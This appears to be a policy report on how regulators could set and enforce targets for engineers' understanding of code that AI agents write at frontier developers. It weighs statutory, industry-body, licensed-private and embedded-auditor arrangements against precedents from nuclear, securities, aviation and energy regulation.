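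Owning a model should not automatically give a company every job involved in managing its risks. Online platforms already split one such job with outsiders. Experts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, apply public law to identify images of child sexual abuse. Platforms do most of the searching, using digital fingerprints the center shares to find and remove copies.

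Human understanding is harder to divide this way because a good question about a training pipeline depends on how that pipeline works, whereas an abusive image is the same on every platform. Outsiders would need the developer's help to write the questions, and the developer could steer them towards easy ones.

Suppose a developer's AI agents spend three weeks rewriting the filter that removes dangerous material, such as instructions for making nerve agents, from a model's training data. Three engineers direct the agents, a person approves every change, and all the automated tests pass. The engineers can describe the filter's design, but none of them knows that it now keeps any document it cannot process within two seconds.

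If the developer makes all four choices, it can define understanding as the ability to describe a system's design, and this team will meet the target.

### A minimum set by law

A legislature could make the four choices itself or give them to an agency. The resulting rule might require that, for any code that affects what a model learns, at least one employee can explain without AI help how the code fails. An inspector would ask the filter team what happens to documents that the filter cannot process. The team would answer wrongly, and the developer could not train on the filtered data until it had fixed the code and an employee could explain it.

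American nuclear regulation shows how a company can help with such a test without controlling it. Reactor operators must pass a written examination and an operating test to get a federal licence. The company that runs the plant may write the questions, because it knows the plant. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the topics, approves the questions and decides who gets a licence.

Bodkin and colleagues cite this as a precedent for certifying what people know, but caution that such schemes cover engineered systems whose principles experts understand well, unlike AI models. That objection barely applies to the filter, which is ordinary software. A bigger difference is that a reactor changes slowly, while agents might rewrite the filter again next month. An AI law would therefore have to test people on particular pieces of work, because a licence earned in January might be weak evidence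 of what its holder understood in June.

A public standard can also go out of date. American bank regulators issued guidance in 2011 on managing the risks of the models banks use. When they revised it in 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI because it was "novel and rapidly evolving", as Bodkin and colleagues note.

However, some rules go out of date faster than others. Some developers already work in ways that conflict with a rule that a person must read every change to the code. But requiring someone to be able to explain how the filter fails would have made sense before coding agents existed, and would still make sense if agents wrote all the code. A legislature could write that definition of understanding into the statute and let an agency update the required level and the list of systems it covers. The agency would still need staff who could understand the engineers' answers.

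### A supervised industry body

*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes copying American securities regulation. Every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to the dealers' association whose inspections Braithwaite cited. FINRA writes binding rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve these rules and requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry. Members' fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

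Thomas wants Congress to create a similar supervising agency for AI and make every frontier developer join an industry body. That body would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that included every major developer except xAI when Thomas was writing. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Researchers on loan from the developers would help write the audit rules. Minor rule changes would take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them, while larger ones would need public comment and approval within months.

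Under this scheme, engineers from rival companies would help decide what a team must know about a data filter. They would probably write better questions than an agency could, because they have built filters and seen them fail. The agency could reject a standard that was too easy to meet. The industry body's examiners would then question the team, and the body could suspend a model trained on the filtered data. Thomas suggests that the agency might also have the power to sue if the body did nothing.

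The main attraction is that all developers would face the same rule, so none would fall behind its rivals by stopping to understand the filter. Thomas also expects the scheme to protect developers from antitrust claims when they agree on safety standards.

But a common rule that stops one company from undercutting the others can still be an easy standard that they all agreed on, and if engineers everywhere have stopped reading the code, every member would benefit from one. Something similar happened on the Nasdaq market. In 1994 economists reported that dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The dealers' own association was supposed to be policing them. The SEC later required more outsiders on the association's governing board, including members of the public.

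Thomas accepts that incumbents might capture the body, but argues that they already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an agency could watch a dozen developers more closely than the SEC can watch more than 3,000 brokers. That is true, but a dozen companies can also coordinate more easily than 3,000. Thomas says only that the board should balance independent directors with industry representatives. For a human-understanding target, it would be safer to copy FINRA's independent majority and let those directors block any definition that the companies favoured.

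The Frontier Model Forum would have to change a great deal to become a binding body. Its technical report on outside assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) described them as a complement to companies' internal assessments, for use "where appropriate". A binding body would have to require outside tests even when a member thought them inappropriate.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for comprehension audits, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private organisations to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these private regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Governments would supervise the regulators and could revoke their licences.

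For the filter, the government might require that, for 95 percent of the changes that affect a model's training data, someone can explain how the code fails. The government would set the level and broad definition of understanding, and the private regulator would choose how to measure it. One regulator might interview the team, while another might plant a fault in the filter and see whether the engineers could find it. If the team failed, the regulator would withhold its approval until the engineers understood the code. Competition between regulators could be valuable because nobody yet knows which test of understanding works best.

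Private regulators might also compete to be lenient. If developers can choose their regulator, one that asks easy questions will attract more customers than one that asks about unreadable documents. Thomas points out that the government could check the regulators' results only by developing and running its own tests, which would duplicate much of their work.

The government could reduce the duplication by regrading a random sample of recorded audits. If one in ten of a regulator's passes should have been failures, regrading 40 of them would expose at least one mistake more than 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). But the regraders could only catch wrong answers to questions the regulator had asked. If a lenient regulator never asked the filter team about unreadable documents, the recording would contain no wrong answer about them to catch. The government would also have to check for missing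 questions, and sometimes repeat an audit with new ones.

Voluntary versions of the idea are weaker because a developer that expected its filter team to fail could decline to take part. Thomas describes a Californian bill, SB 813, under which a state commission would license "independent verification organizations", and companies they verified could gain some protection from lawsuits. Another proposal would let developers choose among private governing bodies. If one member's lapse caused a body to lose its certification, every member would lose its legal protection. This would give members a reason to watch one another, but Thomas doubts that it would work in a body with few members.

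### Auditors inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year might never hear about the filter. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, from limited to very high. According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors at the upper three levels would have deep access for months at a time and could interview staff about how things work in practice. That access is enough for a comprehension audit, though Brundage and colleagues did not propose testing what staff understand.

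Existing standards require less. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for outside evaluators covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but not to the underlying code or the people who wrote it, so an evaluator could meet it without speaking to the filter team. Anthropic and OpenAI also hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. ISO 42001 auditors check that a company has suitable management processes, not whether the staff understand their work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is about testing models' capabilities and safeguards.

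Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, later went further and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, says the team has six members, who have company laptops and office space. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

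If the filter belonged to Anthropic, METR's researchers might hear about the rewrite within days and could ask the engineers about it. But Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic's promise nor a similar one from OpenAI includes testing human understanding. Nobody has given the evaluators a definition of understanding or a required level of it, and if they found that the engineers did not understand the filter, Anthropic would decide what to do.

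The evaluators can at least publish criticism. Anthropic has given up any right to veto METR's findings, and Сизов reports that it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and information about model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic had broader rights to redact METR's October assessment of its research, but METR could disclose whether its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Under those terms, METR could probably announce that a team had failed a comprehension audit, but might not be able to say which system the team had misunderstood.

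Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners have authority as well as access, because they work for an agency that can penalize the bank. METR has access to Anthropic but cannot stop a training run. Embedded auditors would therefore work best alongside a legal minimum or a supervised industry body, which could provide the standard and consequences for failing to meet it.

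The table shows who would make the four choices under each arrangement. For embedded auditors, it describes what Anthropic and OpenAI have promised so far.

| Arrangement | Definition | Level | Measurement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | Legislature | Agency | Agency inspectors | Agency, under powers set by statute |
| Supervised industry body | Industry body, subject to the agency's approval | Industry body, subject to the agency's approval | Industry body's examiners | Industry body; the agency can step in |
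| Licensed private regulators | Government, in broad terms | Government | Private regulator that the developer hires | Private regulator withholds approval; government can revoke its licence |
| Embedded auditors | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Evaluators have the access but no mandate to test understanding | Developer |

Anthropic and OpenAI both now support binding law. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include audits and embedded evaluators, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A leading company can still propose a good rule, but its proposal deserves as much scrutiny as a target it sets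 for itself, especially on who appoints the auditors.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason not to fail the filter team just before a big training run. Bodkin and colleagues add that an auditor who takes no money may still depend on the developer for continued access. They think a strong remedy would be mandatory audits by auditors the developer does not choose. Under the Illinois audit law, developers still hire their own auditors.

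An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make a large difference. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories and moved about half of them to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

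The experiment tested these changes together, so it does not show how much each one helped. Random assignment and a central fund would be easy to copy in audits of AI developers. Repeating a measurement would be harder, because the filter team would learn from the first audit and do better in the second.

Anthropic has proposed something similar for federal law. According to The Decoder, large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from looking for the most lenient one ("evaluator shopping"). This would remove much of evaluators' incentive to be lenient, provided that developers had no control over the ratings.

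### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei has compared the regulation AI needs with the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Aircraft regulation includes a well-documented failure of delegated checking.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work. It used to appoint many of these people itself, and they reported to its engineers. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers.

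The 737 MAX included new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later increased this to 2.5 degrees, but did not send the agency certification documents describing the change. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would be catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

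The House transportation committee found in its 2020 investigation that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result but did not report it to the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential "undue pressure" from the company. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

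The design failed because the people doing the checking were not independent of Boeing. The government had kept control of the safety standard and the final approval, but Boeing chose, paid and managed the people the FAA relied on to tell it what needed attention. Among other problems, the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, so putting a public agency in charge is no guarantee either.

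Congress kept the delegation system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing selects, and the law forbids managers from interfering with their work. The FAA can still use Boeing's knowledge while having more say over who speaks for the government.

A law that set a strict public definition of understanding but let developers certify their own teams would repeat the mistake. The certifier might be the only person at the company who noticed that the filter kept unreadable documents, and might report to a manager waiting to start the training run.

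### Finding enough auditors

Few people outside the developers could question the filter team competently, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the organisations that could supply auditors are new and small.

The number of auditors needed is not very large, however. At the pace of the proposed pilot, two full-time auditors could do the 17 audits a quarter needed to detect a general collapse in understanding at one developer, so about two dozen could cover twelve developers. Detecting a failure rate of 5 percent would take 90 audits a quarter at each developer, which would require about eight auditors per developer, or roughly a hundred in all.

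Paying the auditors would be harder. Anyone who could do this work could probably get a job at a developer, with shares in the company. Thomas would fund an industry body through fees so that government pay limits wouldn't stop it from offering market salaries. Developers could also lend staff to the auditors, but people on loan may be reluctant to embarrass a company they will soon return to. Bodkin and colleagues would exclude auditors from judging work they had contributed to or supervised, and regularly rotate in new auditors. Barring auditors from joining an audited company for a year or two would give more protection but make recruitment harder.

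Auditors could examine more material by using AI to prepare. Bodkin and colleagues allow this as long as the auditors conduct the meeting and grade it from their own understanding. They also want a review board to watch for auditors who rely on AI too much. An auditor who accepted an AI system's summary of the filter could miss the two-second limit just as easily as the engineers did.

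## Whether a regulator could recognise a weak target

Supporters and critics of self-set targets disagree about whether compulsory planning changes what firms do, whether firms soften the measures they control, and whether an outsider can tell when they do. Evidence from other industries partly supports both sides. Factories that had to plan for less pollution cut it by more than other factories did, and German banks that measured their own risk under-reported it. These findings don't settle whether firms should set their own targets, because much depends on whether a regulator can recognise soft ones. If it can, it could reject them and keep the benefits of planning, but otherwise it would be giving them official approval.

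A regulator would find a weak definition harder to recognise than a low percentage. If a developer's rubric left out the question of what happens when part of a training run fails, an official who had never watched a team get that question wrong might not notice.

### What approval costs

An agency may be able to approve every firm's rules without being overwhelmed by paperwork. Officials at the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, which approved coal companies' plans for ventilation, dust control and roof support, told Braithwaite that approvals had been slow when the system was new, but that by then most took only a couple of person-days. About 90 percent of the dust plans were agency questionnaires that the company filled in. An innovative plan needed a long written explanation and could take up to thirty person-days. Companies usually consulted officials informally before submitting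 anything unusual.

An AI developer's target would count as innovative for years, but there are few developers. If each review took thirty person-days, as mining officials estimated for an innovative mine plan, an agency could review targets from twelve developers in 360 person-days, which is less than two officials' work for a year. Frequent revisions would add to this. Anthropic put five versions of its safety policy into effect between February and July 2026. If all twelve developers submitted five versions a year, the agency would need about eight officials. Even if each review took ten times as long, about sixteen people could review one target from each developer every year. The mining officials were estimating their own workload, and AI specialists cost more than mine inspectors, but the cost of approval is not a strong objection when there are so few firms.

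Delay could be a bigger problem, especially if outsiders take part. According to figures Braithwaite cites, in 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a construction permit for a nuclear power plant when only the applicant was involved, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing. If a target for human understanding took 29 months to approve, the developer would probably have abandoned the way of working it described. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to give a public-interest group a full seat in negotiations would therefore need strict deadlines.

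The mining officials could also work quickly because they knew what to look for. The regulations set separate standards for seven kinds of roof support, and a company with its own design had to show that the design would protect miners at least as well. Even so, officials do not seem to have caught every bad plan. One coal mining official told Braithwaite that the country's last four major disasters "could be attributed to a weak plan."

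Braithwaite expected aviation officials to approve standard procedures for a New York to London flight almost automatically, but hoped they would examine an unusual route very carefully. In 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. Braithwaite thought the lack of special scrutiny for that route was partly responsible. An AI regulator would have no routine cases at first, so it would need to examine every target as carefully as an unusual route.

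### Staff, money and access

The public bodies that might do this work differ greatly in size, and none was designed to judge what engineers understand. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 does not require it to employ anyone who can read training code. New York's new office is part of a department that has long questioned banks and insurers about their internal controls, but it will still need people who know how developers train models.

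The European Commission said in 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people. Only some of them would supervise frontier developers, because the staff would include lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and the office also promotes AI research and adoption. The office has better access than the American state offices because it can demand documents and evaluate models.

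Britain's AI Security Institute probably has the most relevant expertise. The government launched its predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the predecessor of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies test models, but neither can reject a developer's framework, and both have relied on developers to give them access voluntarily.

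Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that outside evaluators usually get with the access they would need to check the claims that AI rules ask companies to make. They ranked access on five levels, from observing a model's behaviour to working inside the company on behalf of a government. For each of the seven sets of rules they examined closely, evaluators lacked the access to verify at least one kind of claim. SB 53 did worst, because checking the claims it requires about catastrophic risk would take access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely get. The ratings depend partly on Seth and Sankarapu's judgments about what each law implies.

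Checking human understanding requires a different kind of access. An examiner could inspect every number in a model without learning whether anyone understood the training run that produced it, so the examiner needs access to the code, the logs and, above all, the engineers. In one respect this is easier for a developer to grant, because the examiner can question staff without being given the model. But the examiner would need a say in whom to question, as in a comprehension audit, because otherwise the company could send its best-prepared engineer every time.

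### What nursing-home inspectors could judge

Even with the staff and the access, officials would have to make consistent judgments about something as vague as understanding. Research on nursing homes suggests that this may be easier than it sounds. From the late 1980s, Australian inspectors judged homes against 31 broad standards, such as whether residents had privacy and dignity and whether the home felt like a home. American inspectors applied more than 500 federal rules, most of them far more specific.

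*The Politics of Legalism*, by Braithwaite and Braithwaite, showed that inspectors do not necessarily apply specific rules more consistently than vague ones. It described a "reliability paradox", in which making one part of the law more reliable can make the whole body of law less so. Two inspectors may agree on whether a nursing home has broken a narrow rule. But no inspector can properly check 500 rules in one visit, so different inspectors concentrate on different rules and reach different verdicts on the same home. With 31 standards, an Australian team could consider all of them, discuss each with residents and staff, and argue over the rating before settling on it.

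This is a reason to be careful about adding a detailed rule for every weakness in a target. A regulator might do better with a few broad questions, such as whether the team can explain how its system fails and whether the team would notice a failure. Examiners could then spend their time on follow-up questions instead of working through a list.

The comparison has limits, though. Nurses who had spent years seeing good and bad care carried out many of the Australian inspections. Nobody has comparable experience of judging whether a team understands what its AI agents built. Reliability also means only that judgments are consistent, while validity means that they measure the right thing. If two examiners are both impressed by an engineer who speaks fluently but knows little, they will agree and both be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues aim for 90 percent agreement between auditors, which would test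 consistency but would not catch this mistake.

Inspection can also become a ritual. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) gives a central place to ritualism, which means going through the motions of a rule while losing sight of its purpose. The book draws on some three decades of research in the United States, England and Australia, according to a review by Aherne (2009). If a nursing home has to provide activities, staff can wheel residents into a room, record their attendance and let them sleep through the event. The staff may sincerely believe that complete records are what good care requires, which makes ritualism harder to recognise than fraud.

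A developer could fall into the same habit with an honest target. Its engineers might spend the morning before each examination reading an AI-written summary of their own system, pass, then go back to approving changes they haven't read. The regulator could become ritualistic as well. When 90 percent of dust plans are completed questionnaires, the agency may have found an efficient way to handle simple cases or may have stopped thinking about them. The percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

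A regulator could check for a weak target by asking the developer which training runs or releases it had delayed because staff did not understand something, and what they learned before going ahead. If the developer could not name any after two years of rapid automation, its staff might be exceptionally good, but more likely the target was too easy or nobody took it seriously.

### A scheme that rewards honest targets

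A regulator might not need to recognise a weak target if firms had a reason to set honest ones. Soviet planners faced this problem with factories, because a manager who earned a bonus for beating a quota had a reason to understate what the factory could produce. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses a reform, introduced from 1971, that let each factory choose its own target and made the bonus depend on both the target and the result.

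In a simplified version, the factory picks a target *t* and then achieves a result *y*. It earns

*bt* + *a*(*y* − *t*) if it meets the target, or

*bt* − *c*(*t* − *y*) if it misses,

where *a* is smaller than *b*, and *b* is smaller than *c*. The factory earns *b* for each unit it promises and delivers, only *a* for each unit it delivers beyond its promise, and loses *c* for each unit it promises and fails to deliver.

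Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 2 and *c* is 3, and the manager knows that the factory can produce 80. With a target of 60, the manager earns 120 for the promise and 20 for the extra output, or 140 in all. With a target of 100, the manager earns 200 for the promise but loses 60 for the shortfall, which also leaves 140. With a target of 80, the true figure, the manager earns 160. This is the most the manager can earn, because each unit added to the target adds 2 for the promise but takes away 1 for extra output if the target is below 80, or 3 for the shortfall if it is above.

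Managers rarely know exactly what they will achieve. Weitzman showed that a manager who wants the highest average bonus will choose a target that the factory has a (*c* − *b*)/(*c* − *a*) chance of meeting. With the numbers above, that chance is one half. Raising *c* to 6 would make it four-fifths, so heavier penalties for missing a target produce more cautious promises. A manager who dislikes risk will be more cautious still. Weitzman thought planners should set the three numbers according to how much society gains from a promised unit and from an unexpected one, and how much it loses from a shortfall.

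Weitzman also suggested using the scheme in government contracts, for example to get an honest estimate of what an experimental nuclear reactor would cost. Applying it to AI developers is this report's own inference. The result *y* could be the percentage of randomly chosen pieces of work that the responsible staff can explain, and the reward could be a discount on the fees that a developer pays its regulator. A developer would then gain nothing by promising 60 percent if it expected to reach 80.

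But the scheme works only if someone other than the developer measures *y*. The table shows what a developer would earn if it made its own test easy enough to raise a score of 80 to 100.

| Target | Reward if a strict test gives 80 | Reward if the developer's softer test gives 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 140 | 160 |
| 80 | 160 | 180 |
| 100 | 140 | 200 |

The developer now does best by promising 100 and delivering a measured 100. It then predicts its score perfectly and earns 40 more than an honest developer with the same staff. The scheme still rewards accurate predictions, but the developer is no longer predicting how well its staff understand the work. The regulator would see an ambitious target met exactly, just as it would if the scheme were working.

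Even with an independent test, a developer might hold back if it expected good results to bring a harder target later. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed this problem for firms under planners, which have to weigh today's bonus against tomorrow's quota. It could also arise if a regulator let developers experiment for a few years and then made the best target compulsory for everyone. A developer that expected this might avoid showing how much its staff could explain. The regulator could reduce the problem by fixing the terms several years in advance, as the Soviet reform was supposed to do, but AI development may change too much in that time for the terms to remain sensible.

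### Ofgem's menu

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, tried a similar idea with real companies. It limits what gas and electricity network monopolies can charge, so it has to estimate their costs, which the companies know better than it does. From 2005 it used a menu called the Information Quality Incentive. Each company forecast its spending, and the lower the forecast was relative to Ofgem's own estimate, the larger the share of any savings the company could keep. Ofgem set the payments so that, in theory, a company would always earn most by forecasting what it really expected to spend.

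Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reproduces the menu for electricity and gas transmission. The table applies the menu to a company that will spend £100 million, the same amount that Ofgem estimates.

| Company's forecast | Company's reward |
|---|---|
| £100 million | £2.50 million |
| £110 million | £2.38 million |
| £120 million | £2.00 million |
| £130 million | £1.38 million |
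| £140 million | £0.50 million |

A company earns the most by forecasting its costs honestly, but exaggerating them by 10 percent would lose it only £120,000. If the exaggeration also influenced Ofgem's estimate, the company could gain. Suppose it forecast about £116 million and persuaded Ofgem to raise its estimate from £100 million to about £105 million. Under the same menu, the company's reward for spending £100 million would be about £5 million, twice what it would have earned with an honest forecast.

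In the price controls that began in 2013, companies' forecasts were consistently higher than what they spent or later expected to spend, by more than 20 percent in some groups. This doesn't prove that they exaggerated, because part of the gap could reflect real savings, as Ofgem acknowledged. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), which Ofgem commissioned, found that companies had become more efficient but had also benefited from lower prices for labour and materials than Ofgem had allowed for. A weak target can therefore be hard to recognise even afterwards, since Ofgem had years of spending records and still could not say exactly how much of the gap came from good management and how much from inflated forecasts.

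Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) concluded that the menu had "limited impact" and proposed abolishing it. Ofgem's estimates were not fully independent of the companies' forecasts, so companies could hope to influence them. Companies might also prefer a high forecast because it protected them from overspending, even if it reduced their expected profit. The menu was also complicated, and Weitzman had mentioned reports of Soviet enterprises that had trouble understanding their scheme. Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies paid their managers in a way that rewarded accurate forecasts, so the people preparing the numbers may have had little reason to care about the menu.

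The water regulator, Ofwat, also gave up its menu. According to CEPA, it did so after the Competition and Markets Authority, which hears appeals from regulated companies, decided that the menu would have done little to make forecasts more accurate. Ofwat's version was weaker than Ofgem's in one respect, because companies chose from the menu after Ofwat had set their cost allowances.

A regulator can also undermine a menu by changing it later. British Gas Trading, which sells energy and pays the network companies' charges, accused Ofgem of adjusting the incentive in those companies' favour after they had submitted their plans, to spare them penalties for plans that were not credible. Oxera's *Electricity distribution* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority partly upheld the challenge to the incentive. An AI regulator would face strong pressure to weaken a strict penalty that threatened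 to delay an important model, and developers that expected this would have less reason to be honest.

Ofgem's proposed replacement took more account of what the regulator did not know. Companies would gain or lose more where Ofgem could estimate costs independently, and less where it had to rely on what they said. In one of Ofgem's examples, a company expects to spend 500 and 100 on two items that Ofgem can estimate, and 400 on one that it cannot. Ofgem sets the company's share of any saving or overspend at 50 percent for the first two and zero for the third, for a weighted average of 30 percent. Oxera's *RIIO-ED2 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* describes later rules for electricity distributors, in which the share ranges from 15 to 50 percent depending on Ofgem's confidence in their proposed costs.

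The same principle would make sense for human understanding. A regulator could attach large rewards and penalties to a target that its own examiners had tested, and small ones to a target that only the developer had assessed. The developer would then have a reason to make its work easier to examine.

### An estimate the developer cannot influence

Money spent on pipes and cables is fairly easy to count, which gave Ofgem an advantage that an AI regulator would lack. Ofgem also planned to judge electricity distributors partly on three less familiar measures of how well they ran their networks. According to its *Changes to electricity distribution System Operation incentive governance document*, it could not use them because of poor data, a lack of historical figures and problems with the method. A regulator that asked for human-understanding targets now would have all three problems.

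A regulator could start by making its own estimate before reading any developer's target. Ofgem proposed something like this for its new scheme, in which companies would submit their plans without seeing its forecast of their costs. An AI regulator could choose thirty recent pieces of work at random from each developer and have its own examiners question the teams. If 60 percent passed, and the developer then proposed a rubric under which 95 percent of the same work would pass, about ten teams that failed the regulator's test would pass the developer's. The regulator could read the transcripts of those teams' examinations to see which questions the developer had left out.

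Thirty examinations at each of twelve developers would occupy about ten full-time examiners for a year, at the pace of the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose. The European and British bodies could probably afford that, but they would need authority to question engineers. Independence would be harder to secure. CEPA noted that Ofgem relied more on companies' own proposals in electricity and gas transmission, where it had few companies to compare. An AI regulator would also have few developers to compare.

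The regulator's own questions could be weak too. CEPA advised Ofgem to have a team look for ways companies might exploit a new scheme before Ofgem adopted it. An AI regulator could do this with any proposed test of understanding, including its own. For instance, it could check whether engineers who had never worked on a system could pass after a day with an AI-written summary of it.
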